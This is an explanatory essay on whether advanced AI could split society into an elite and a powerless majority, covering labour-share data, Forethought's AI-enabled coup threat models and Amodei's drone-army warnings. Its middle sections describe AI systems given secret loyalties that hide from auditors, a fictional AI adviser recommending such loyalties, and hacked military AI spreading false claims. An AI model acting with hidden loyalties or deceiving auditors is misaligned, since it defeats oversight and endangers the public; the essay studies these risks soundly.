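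People have influence in the economy as workers, and as consumers who spend what they earn. They have influence in the state as taxpayers, and as the soldiers, police, clerks and judges who apply the rules and can use their own judgement. The paper extends the idea to culture. So far every ideology has needed people to believe it and pass it on, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep a harmful idea in circulation without relying on human followers, which could help an elite secure legitimacy. Drago and Laine note that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its place, and they expect a future underclass surrounded by very persuasive AI to do the same.

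Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in either direction. A government can correct an industry by regulating it, as people usually expect, but the industry can also influence the government. For decades tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gained from replacing workers could do the same on a larger scale, and the laws they obtained would make them richer still.

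A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but it makes citizens depend on the state for their living when the state no longer needs their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made propaganda, it gains influence over what people hear about the government. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would help with that, but it would also give more power to anyone who could manipulate public opinion.

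These examples make redistribution look less safe, but they don't show that it must fail. Voters can defend an allowance at the next election, which they couldn't do if it were a gift from a dictator. Most retired people already live partly on payments from a state that no longer needs their work, and they can defend those payments by voting, as can younger relatives who expect the same pension. The paper's pessimism depends on people's votes losing their power at the same time as they lose their wages. That could happen, but the loss of wages alone would not cause it.

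Competition that removes the workers could go on to remove the owners' control as well, instead of leaving a small elite in charge. The outcome would then be closer to an AI takeover than to the split. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that keep close human control over their AI systems might lose to companies that don't, and decisions would then pass to machines that nobody properly supervises. Drago and Laine similarly imagine boards replacing chief executives with AI.

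### Neglect, dependence and elimination

If the owners do keep control and no longer need anyone else, they could ignore the majority, support it or kill it. Writers often treat these outcomes as interchangeable, but each depends on a premise that isn't part of the economic argument.

Owners could neglect everyone else just by no longer hiring, buying or paying taxes for schools. The people they ignored could still grow food, build houses and teach one another's children, as their ancestors did, unless they also lost the land, energy and tools to do so. The owners might take these by force or outbid everyone else for them. A family with its own farm might manage for a long time, while a tenant in a large city would be in trouble within a month. Drago and Laine predict that most people would be unable to support themselves, but they argue mainly from the loss of wages and public spending,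 which would not make people destitute unless they also lost access to resources. Frase is more explicit about this in the interview with Karlin, where he says workers depend on bosses because they control no means of production. He expects people to die of untreated disease, climate disasters and resource wars even without a campaign to kill them.

Dependence on handouts requires owners or governments that are willing to pay and recipients who can't force them to continue. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone born without capital can change anything. Such a life would be more secure for people with shares in the robot companies, or a vote that could change the government, than for people living on charity, who would have no claim to the money. Even shares and votes need courts and police to enforce them, so this outcome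 also depends on who commands the force.

Even if the rich no longer needed workers, they would still need a motive to kill them. Frase thinks that motive would mostly be fear that a poor and superfluous population might take their property. If the rich tried to buy off the poor, the poor might keep asking for more, and if the rich hid behind walls, the walls might one day fail. Szetela quotes Frase as writing that, once rulers no longer depend on workers, the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

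But the split already assumes a majority with no military leverage, and people who can't fight back are not much of a danger. Fear would be a motive for killing them mainly while the elite was strong enough to win but unsure it would stay that way. After that, a selfish elite's only reason would be the resources they used up. Elimination also requires people willing to order mass murder, and no faction among the powerful both able and willing to stop them. It needs more extra premises than either of the other two outcomes, and nothing in labour economics bears on most of them. Handouts, by contrast, could turn into neglect fairly easily if the next generation of owners felt less generous.

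### Jobs and labour's share in 2026

American workers' share of national income is at its lowest in the official statistics. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). For businesses outside farming, the share fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Kulveit and colleagues, using another dataset, describe the American labour share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

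AI did not cause most of this decline. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, which was two decades before ChatGPT. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, attributes it to workers' weaker bargaining power, globalisation and technological change in general. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), thinks even the recent rise in productivity mostly came before AI could have contributed much. If an AI boom does come, McGeever expects companies and shareholders to receive most of the gains, though he accepts that AI could raise wages instead.

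Workers still receive more than half of the income. In Phillips's series their share fell by 12.5 points in about 65 years, and at that pace it would take about another 280 years to reach zero. This figure gives a rough idea of how far the share is from zero, but it isn't a forecast, because no one in this debate expects the pace to stay constant. Pay can also rise while the share falls. McGeever cites an estimate that American hourly pay rose by 33 per cent between 1980 and 2025, while productivity rose by more than 90 per cent.

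The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of millions of American workers. It found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept up with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

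The 19 per cent measures how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind employment in the others, not a loss of 19 jobs in every hundred. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same authors, reports that young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. For every 100 exposed jobs, about 89 remained, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if they had grown at the same rate as the others. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

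The details fit the first stage of Drago and Laine's prediction fairly well. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. But base pay has hardly changed so far, and experienced workers with knowledge that is hard to write down have gained jobs.

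Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies. They also admit that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the research as still at a very early stage.

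The economic argument holds only if employers and governments stop needing most people, whatever their age or experience. A shortage of first jobs in some occupations is a much smaller change, even if AI caused all of it. The process could still begin this way, because companies that stop training beginners will have fewer experienced people later and more reason to replace them with software.

Employment figures would show only part of the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Drago and Laine would watch government revenue, about 30 per cent of which comes from oil in Norway and about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They would treat a similar reliance on taxes from AI companies as a sign that the intelligence curse had taken hold.

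## The argument that a small group could take control suddenly

Changes in wages and tax revenue would take years, which would give voters time to respond, but a coup could take away their vote before most of them knew there was any danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research institute Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country with little or no human help, and that established democracies would be at risk too.

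### How a few battalions can take a country

Successful coups used to be common, with more than 200 between 1950 and 2010 according to Forethought. In a military coup, officers send troops to seize important buildings and intimidate anyone who might resist. In an executive coup, a head of state who came to office lawfully removes the checks on that office one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. He thinks mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well.

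A military coup needs far fewer troops than a civil war. Davidson's explanation comes from Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone in the military that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and count on nobody contradicting them. Some have called the top commanders to a meeting and told them that everyone present had agreed to the coup. When nobody objected, each commander concluded that the others supported it.

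Suppose an army has ten brigades and one joins a plot to take power. The other nine prefer the old government, but each will fight only if it expects at least four others to fight too. If each expects the others to fight, all nine fight and the plot fails. If each expects the others to stay in barracks, none of them fights and a single brigade takes the country. The plotters can therefore win without defeating the other nine brigades if they convince each one that too few others will fight.

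For this reason, Forethought argues that a coup would not require a fully automated army. A robot force equivalent to a few battalions might be enough if the remaining forces did not intervene. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10 per cent of the military's AI systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a confused constitutional crisis. Programming armed robots to do nothing when the law is unclear would therefore help a plotter, even though it seems cautious.

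The comparison with past coups has a weakness. When human soldiers join a coup, other soldiers learn that people like themselves are changing sides. They could not infer the same from robots joining, because robots would obey their commander whatever anyone else thought. The human brigades might still expect one another to resist, especially in the United States, where Davidson says military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect the same of their colleagues. The plotter would then have to win by force or find another way to deceive them. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI system that most of the military relies on for advice and use it to spread the message that the coup already has broad support.

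### The AI this would require

Forethought considered the AI of 2025 too limited to help much with a coup. The argument concerns systems that are better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people and hacking. They would also have to control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, people disagreed widely about when such systems would exist, if ever, but many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

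Forethought calculates that if such AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies at once. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a full-time worker, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

That calculation starts from a large assumption, and its workers would exist only on computers. They could plan a coup or search for flaws in software, but factories would still have to build any robots that guarded a parliament. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, robots would cost less than almost any soldier, but engineers have not yet built one that can do a soldier's job.

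### Three ways to do without helpers

Forethought describes three risk factors, each a way such AI could replace the people a plotter now needs. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI system is openly built to obey one leader or a small group over the law. The second is secret loyalty, in which a system has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI much stronger than anyone else's.

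Singular loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. Even well-meaning designers would find this hard to settle, because a president and a court may each claim to have the law on their side in a constitutional crisis, and generals will not want a robot that questions orders in the middle of a war. Davidson told AXRP that current law might well allow military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

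Secret loyalties would be most useful to the head of an AI company. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect, and putting it into a major model would have taken a lot of work by people who might talk. If AI systems did that work, no employee would need to know, and the plot would be much more likely to stay secret. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs ten people would stay secret about 60 per cent of the time, and one that needs a hundred less than 1 per cent.

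Methods of finding hidden loyalties may improve as fast as methods of hiding them. But Forethought worries that auditors would be at a disadvantage, because the company hiding the loyalty would have the best AI, and the auditors would have weaker AI and less access to the model.

A single company could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI, and so could a few people inside a company. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test for AI models. Forethought expects fewer leading developers as costs rise, or if one company automates AI research first and pulls ahead, or if a government merges the companies' work into a single project. Inside a company, the chief executive might demand unrestricted use of a model that was too dangerous for most employees to use. Keeping a model that can design weapons away from the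 public makes sense as a protection against terrorists, but it also leaves fewer people able to stop whoever has it.

Each risk factor makes the others worse. A chief executive whose AI researchers are openly loyal can order them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which can do the same to the generation after that. A president with exclusive access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army and whether the robots were loyal enough to rely on. Secretly loyal systems could create exclusive access by working at full strength for one person and giving everyone else poor results or bad advice.

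### Four routes to a robot force

Forethought describes four ways in which someone could gain command of enough armed machines for a coup. They suit different members of the elite.

A head of state or a senior officer could exploit a flawed command structure. If the army's robots obey one person, that person can order them to seize power. The commander wouldn't have to hack the robots or hide anything, since the commander already has lawful authority over them and only the order is illegal. Training the robots to respect the law might not prevent this, because the commander could use AI to write a legal justification that they would accept.

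A company that supplies military systems would benefit from building secret loyalties into them. Armies test what they buy, but if the company's AI were far better than everyone else's, the company might be the only one able to check its own products.

Anyone whose hacking tools were much better than the army's defences could take over some of its robots and disable others. Normally this would be very difficult, because an army has many different systems, each with its own flaws. It would be easier if the same AI had designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software.

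The last route is a rapid, secret build-up, the only one that doesn't need a government to have already put autonomous weapons into its army. A head of state could misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its staff and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make small armed drones, which attack leading officials and then patrol the capital.

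AI could also help with an older kind of coup. A president might use it to win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and replace officials who would have refused to go along. This doesn't require robot soldiers, so it could happen sooner than any of the other four, and there might be no single day when people recognised it as a coup.

### Project Prometheus, step by step

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the American government puts the most advanced AI development, and the computing power for it, under a single authority, Project Prometheus. It gives the project's head, a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. For this to happen, AI companies would have to give up their most valuable work, and Congress would have to let one official run it with no board or committee able to overrule him.

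The project develops an AI system that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This works only if the AI systems can do a researcher's entire job and the departing researchers, who would understand the danger better than almost anyone, fail to raise an effective alarm.

Reeves then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. He asks for advice from an AI that only he can use, and it recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His motive at this stage is fear rather than ambition, which is believable because many people who seize power think they are preventing something worse. But the developers must have failed to train the adviser to refuse such requests, or Reeves must have had that training removed.

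His AI workforce builds the hidden loyalty into each new generation, and outside testers fail to find it. This is the most demanding technical step, because the loyalty has to survive every round of retraining and one failure in one copy could reveal it. Forethought answers that no outside organisation has AI good enough to test for it properly, because of the decision to have only one project.

The American military then deploys drones, tanks and communications networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves. For this to happen, generals would have to trust robots with much of the fighting, buy the AI for nearly all of them from one supplier, and have no separate way to switch them off. The lack of a separate off switch seems the easiest of these for a careful army to avoid.

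Finally, the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, and Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't override his orders, and Reeves declares himself head of state. The scenario ends there, but Reeves would still need the remaining human soldiers, the state governments and the police to accept him or give up, and the foreign power not to take advantage of the confusion.

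Forethought offers this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. The early political decisions make the later technical steps much easier. If there had been several independent AI projects, the outside testers would have had better tools and the army would have had other suppliers.

### Amodei and the ten million drones

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, gives a similar warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, directed by AI, that might defeat any army in the world and could also suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. His main fear about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

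A month later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he asked the interviewer to imagine ten million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. With one pilot for each drone, such an army would need ten million people, any of whom could refuse an order. If each person supervised a thousand drones, it would need 10,000 people, and if each supervised a million, it would need ten. The drones might be equally deadly in all three cases, but with only ten people there would be almost nobody to refuse. Salon (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that constitutional protections in the military depend on people who would, he hopes, disobey illegal orders.

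Amodei does not want to ban these weapons outright. He told CBS News that present AI systems are nowhere near reliable enough to run them, but that democracies may need such weapons one day because their enemies will have them. In the essay, he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democratic governments that might turn such tools on their own citizens. He lists AI companies last, and admits that this is awkward for him to say. They have the data centres and the expertise, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he takes the danger from companies more seriously. He recalls that the East India Company took on some state powers, and doubts that either governments or companies alone can safely be trusted with very capable AI.

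Amodei has a large stake in this debate. Anthropic sells AI to the American military and intelligence agencies, but refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. He gave the CBS interview hours after the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Ma (2026) reported that President Trump had just ordered the federal government to stop working with it. So he was defending a business decision as well as a principle. He also wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

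Some critics question Amodei's standing to give such warnings. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, from the UIC Law Library, objects that he treats the commercial race in AI as inevitable, when leaders like him have chosen to take part in it. Small Wars Journal published the complaint that a company cannot claim moral authority over the military uses of its technology while it speeds up the job losses it has predicted. Both are good reasons to be sceptical when Amodei describes his own company's role. But they have little bearing on whether ten people should be able to command ten million drones, because the danger is the same whoever points it out.

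### Rivals, visible factories and loyal soldiers

Several companies are competing to build the best AI, and rivals could in principle expose or resist a plot by any one company. Forethought accepts that the danger would be much greater with a single leading project, but thinks it would still be serious with several. This seems right if the person seizing power is a head of state, because having several suppliers offers no protection if all their robots obey the same office. Competition is a better defence against the head of a company, because rival firms would have AI good enough to search for hidden loyalties and repair weaknesses in the army's software.

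Rivals can keep one another in check only while their AI is similarly powerful. Amodei argues that people can resist powerful AI only with comparably powerful AI, and that the leader may keep pulling ahead once each generation of AI helps to build the next. Even a balance of power between countries would not necessarily protect their own people. Amodei refers to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no great power can conquer the others but each can repress its own population.

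Another objection is that nobody can build an army unnoticed. Forethought agrees for today, because raising an army takes many people a long time, and the government would stop it long before it became dangerous. AI designers and robot workers could make the build-up much quicker, with no human workers to report it. But factories, power lines and deliveries of metal would still be visible, and a government would surely watch a company that owned a large share of the country's robots. In Forethought's scenario, the factories are no secret, and the government is already trying to break up the company. The chief executive only has to hide the switch to weapons production. The plot's success therefore depends on whether the switch takes days or months, and on whether the government acts before the company grows so large.

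The remaining objection is that human soldiers would stay loyal to the constitution, as they nearly always have in mature democracies. Forethought mostly accepts this while armies still have human soldiers. It expects armies to be cautious about replacing them, but to do it anyway if rivals gain an advantage from robots or if war seems close. If armies keep people in most fighting units, plotters would have only harder options. They would have to defeat the soldiers with a secretly built force, bluff them in a partial takeover, or carry out an executive coup without giving them any obviously illegal order.

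### How likely it is

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no percentage in its main text. It says safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them started immediately. Amodei says he is not suggesting that any of the dangers in his essay is likely, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

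The history of coups doesn't provide a usable figure either. There were two hundred successful coups in 61 years, more than three a year, but very few were in robust democracies, so that rate overstates the risk for a country like the United States. Every one of those coups also needed human soldiers, and the risk may be higher than the record suggests if robots can replace them.

Any estimate also has to account for the routes' dependence on the same technology. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance of AI as advanced as Forethought describes, and that each of the four military routes would then have a 4 per cent chance of producing a coup, independently of the others. The chance of at least one coup would be about 15 per cent if the AI arrived and zero if it didn't, or about 7.5 per cent overall. Someone who started with these numbers and then became certain that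 the AI was coming would double their estimate without learning anything new about coups. People may therefore disagree about the risk largely because they disagree about whether the technology will arrive.

### What would have to follow a coup

A coup would give a few people control of armed force, which is only one part of the split. A new ruler who still needed workers, taxpayers and officials would differ from earlier dictators mainly in having more reliable guards. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that military rulers in Ghana eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because many parts of society were dissatisfied and the country could not function well without them. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have let the rulers replace the people who would not cooperate.

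The timing of a coup therefore matters a great deal. A leader who took over when robots made up a tenth of the army would still depend on its human soldiers and on the people who ran the farms, hospitals and power stations. Forethought's point about a few battalions suggests that a coup could come this early, but the population would then still have much of its leverage. The leader would have to keep everyone working while building the machines to replace them. People might strike or refuse orders when they saw what was happening. But they might not, for the same reason that nine brigades can give way to one: few people want to resist an armed government alone.

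Even if the leader managed to replace everyone, they would be excluded only if he chose to exclude them. Reeves promises "a more rational governance structure", and a man in his position could feed and house the whole country. Forethought fears atrocities because nobody could restrain him. It also points out that he could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems, so anyone who helped him to power might be excluded too. If his country were far enough ahead in AI, he might also take control of other countries, whose people would have had no say even in the government he overthrew.

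## The arguments that the split will not happen

Many doubts about the split start with quarrels among the powerful. A leader who could replace even his closest allies would give them a reason to stop him while they still could. Other sceptics think that supporting everyone would cost the rich too little for them to refuse, that voters will protect themselves in time, or that people shut out of the automated economy could run their own. Still others think the machines may stay too limited to replace people or become too capable for anyone to command.

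### Quarrels among the powerful

*Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that most powerful people today would lose out if one small group came to make every important decision, so they have a selfish reason to help prevent it.

The state and the owners of AI companies are likely rivals. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects the state to win, because shareholders own only a legal claim that the state enforces. A government that seizes companies today frightens away the managers and scientists who make them productive. But obedient machines would keep working for the new owner, so a government at war could take the factories and lose nothing. Borretti admits that one post probably won't persuade the many readers who think the rich already control the state.

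Even if he is right, the seizure would only change which few people rule. Rivalry helps ordinary people only when one of the rivals wants their support, and a government that took the robots from their owners would not need the majority any more than the owners did.

Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study why states break down, gives a reason to expect that some people would resist. He notes that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines took over their work, and the horses could do nothing about it. American men without college degrees have more power than horses, but they have done little with it beyond voting for outsiders, because a revolution needs leaders and organisation. AI now threatens the jobs of graduates, who have the skills and connections to provide both.

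Turchin calls frustrated members of the elite who turn against the government "counter-elites". He worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Goldman Sachs has estimated that machines could do 44 per cent of legal work. Turchin writes that many past societies had too many ambitious young people and too few positions for them, and that the usual outcome was revolution, civil war or both.

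Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, argues in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that elites can usually contain popular anger as long as they stay united. He expects democracies to be especially vulnerable once elites divide, because democracies are less willing than autocracies to purge or imprison their surplus graduates.

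The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, thinks the theory is wrong about the present. He objects that Turchin sometimes counts everyone with a high income as elite and sometimes only the holders of rare positions, such as elected office. He adds that American graduates are mostly doing well. The median income of college-educated households was $117,600 when he wrote, against $80,610 for all households. But Mounk accepts an older version of the idea. In 1960 South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and he agrees that a mismatch on that scale can destabilise a country. By that reasoning, the United States could become unstable if AI left its graduates as short of suitable jobs as South Korea's mostly agricultural economy left graduates there.

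The best reply is that a counter-elite needs followers who can do some damage. If armed machines made a crowd harmless, the lawyers leading it would be about as powerless as the horses. It therefore matters a great deal whom machines replace first. Graduates may well lose their jobs before soldiers do, and the unrest would then come while human soldiers could still refuse to put it down. But the unrest could also persuade a frightened government to buy robots sooner.

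Even a weak crowd can be valuable if the elite divides evenly. Suppose two factions have robot forces with strengths of 52 and 48 units. A crowd that could add 5 units through strikes and sabotage would decide the contest, so both factions should be willing to concede a lot for its help. If the forces were 70 and 30, the same crowd could not change the result. The winner might also break its promises, unless it had made a concession that was hard to take back, such as giving the crowd the vote. Rivalry can prevent a seizure of power, but it can also speed one up. 80,000 Hours warns that people who believe their rivals are trying to take control may try to take it first.

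Rivalry between countries might well stop one small group from ruling the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state's bid for dominance through AI would provoke sabotage by other states, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, because they would feel threatened whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it. Rivalry would do less for people inside each country, since a foreign government has much less reason to attack a data centre that runs another country's police than one that threatens its own survival.

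### Support that costs almost nothing

Whoever won these contests might still treat everyone else well, if only because it would cost so little. Scott Alexander makes this case in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a January 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass". Alexander notes that Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, and concludes that the worst that could happen to these readers is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

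Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* explains the arithmetic behind the joke. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would be as large as the whole economy today. Americans redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government, so redistributing 1 per cent is not much to hope for.

The result depends heavily on growth. Suppose a society of 100 people produces 100 units of income before automation. Ten of them then come to own all the machines and receive all the output, and the other 90 earn nothing. Giving each of the 90 the old average income of one unit would always cost 90 units, which becomes a smaller share of output as the economy grows.

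| Size of the economy | Share of output needed to support the 90 | Years to get there at 3% growth | Years to get there at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times as large | 45% | 23 | 3 |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 78 | 9 |
| 100 times as large | 0.9% | 156 | 18 |

In the hundredfold economy, each of the ten owners would keep 991 units instead of 1,000 and would hardly notice. In an economy that had only doubled, they would have to give up almost half of everything, which would take much more than mild goodwill. Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and that the wait might outlast their savings. However, the majority would still have most of its leverage in these early years, when sharing would take the most from the owners, so it would depend less on their kindness.

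The table also assumes that the cost of living stays the same. If companies running AI bid up the price of land and energy until a basic living cost ten times as much, supporting the 90 would take 9 per cent of output even in the hundredfold economy.

People in countries without their own AI companies would have to wait longer. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on who would hold power after such growth, supposes that American billionaires give 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. By the same arithmetic, even a gift of $10,000 each would require their wealth to grow about 1,300-fold.

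Generosity could survive even under a dictator. Autocrats torture dissidents and censor newspapers partly because they fear losing power, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler with nothing to fear would have no rational motive to do either. But spite and fanaticism would remain, and if 1 per cent of output could keep everyone in comfort, a ruler could also fund a great deal of cruelty with the same share.

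The more serious difficulty is that rulers can withdraw their support. Suppose each new generation of rulers has a 95 per cent chance of continuing it. The chance that it lasts through ten generations is then about 60 per cent, and through twenty about 36 per cent. People without leverage could do nothing to improve those odds.

In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people serious concerns, though he sees them as threats to democracy and freedom more than to anyone's income. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he makes the same point as Drago and Laine, that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for countries to serve their citizens.

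### Voters who act in time

Voters in democracies could still make such support a legal right. They could tax the machines or put them partly under public ownership while the people who would have to pay still need workers, soldiers and votes. Electorates, charities and newspapers also hold power, and 80,000 Hours expects them to fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening.

The rules of ownership could matter as much as the amount people own. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent, though comfortable, underclass. It points out that this happens only because the rules let people sell their claims, and whoever writes the rules could forbid such sales. Something similar happened when Russia privatised its industry in the early 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers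 that they could exchange for shares, and many who needed money sold theirs cheaply. A share in the robot companies that paid a dividend but that nobody could sell would avoid this, though its owner couldn't use it to raise money in an emergency.

Heath doubts that voters will achieve this. He writes in Small Wars Journal that attempts to pay for basic services by taxing the wealthy have generally failed because elites dominate the state, and he cites the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that only catastrophes such as wars, plagues and revolutions have ended high inequality. Heath seems too pessimistic about government support, even if he is right about inequality. Alexander puts the share of income that the American government redistributes at 25 per cent, far more than the 1 per cent that Alexander's argument requires, and rich Americans have not managed to abolish this redistribution.

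Timing is a more serious problem. An economy that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold between two American presidential elections, which could leave voters too little time to respond. Slower change could also be dangerous, because wages may rise for years before they collapse, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model. Most voters would then be doing well when they had to limit the owners' power, and many would have no reason to expect the loss they needed to prevent.

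Governments and citizens might get their advice from the companies they need to control. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional firm, Apex AI, whose models advise both the government and the public. By 2032 AI companies pay most of the taxes, and the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power. The government's economic models, which run on Apex software, predict disaster if he blocks it. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which are built on models from one of the two merging companies, and hear persuasive arguments for the merger. The president drops the proposal without anyone having broken a law or cancelled an election.

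For this to work, voters would have to rely on very few AI suppliers and fail to notice the bias. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes a simpler possibility in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins. Most people are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear. Voters would then have used their power to secure an income but no means of defending it.

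This objection also does not apply to most people. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. Many voters elsewhere live in countries with no leading AI company to tax. Even if American voters succeeded completely, people in these countries would be protected only if Americans chose to share with them.

### An economy of their own

People who received neither gifts nor dividends could still trade with one another. An unemployed carpenter could build a house for an unemployed farmer in return for food, even with a robot factory across town.

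They might even trade with the owners. Borretti mentions this possibility and invites anyone who believes in it to argue the case properly. The argument rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot can make 100 tools or 100 loaves in an hour, and a person can make 1 tool or 10 loaves. For every loaf the robot bakes, it makes one fewer tool. If the owner instead buys loaves from the person for half a tool each, the owner saves half a tool per loaf, and the person earns five tools an hour instead of making one.

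But the baker also needs wheat, and growing wheat takes land. Suppose a landowner could earn 20 tools by putting solar panels for a data centre on the land that grows enough wheat for ten loaves. The owner will then want at least 20 tools in rent, but the baker's ten loaves sell for only five. People can use comparative advantage to work out how best to spend their time, but it doesn't guarantee that they can pay for the land, energy and minerals their work requires. English villagers faced a similar problem when landowners enclosed the commons where the villagers had grazed their animals.

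If the villagers owned the land, the same rise in rents would make them rich. A separate economy could therefore work quite well for people who owned farms, wells and mines, as long as a court or an army protected their title.

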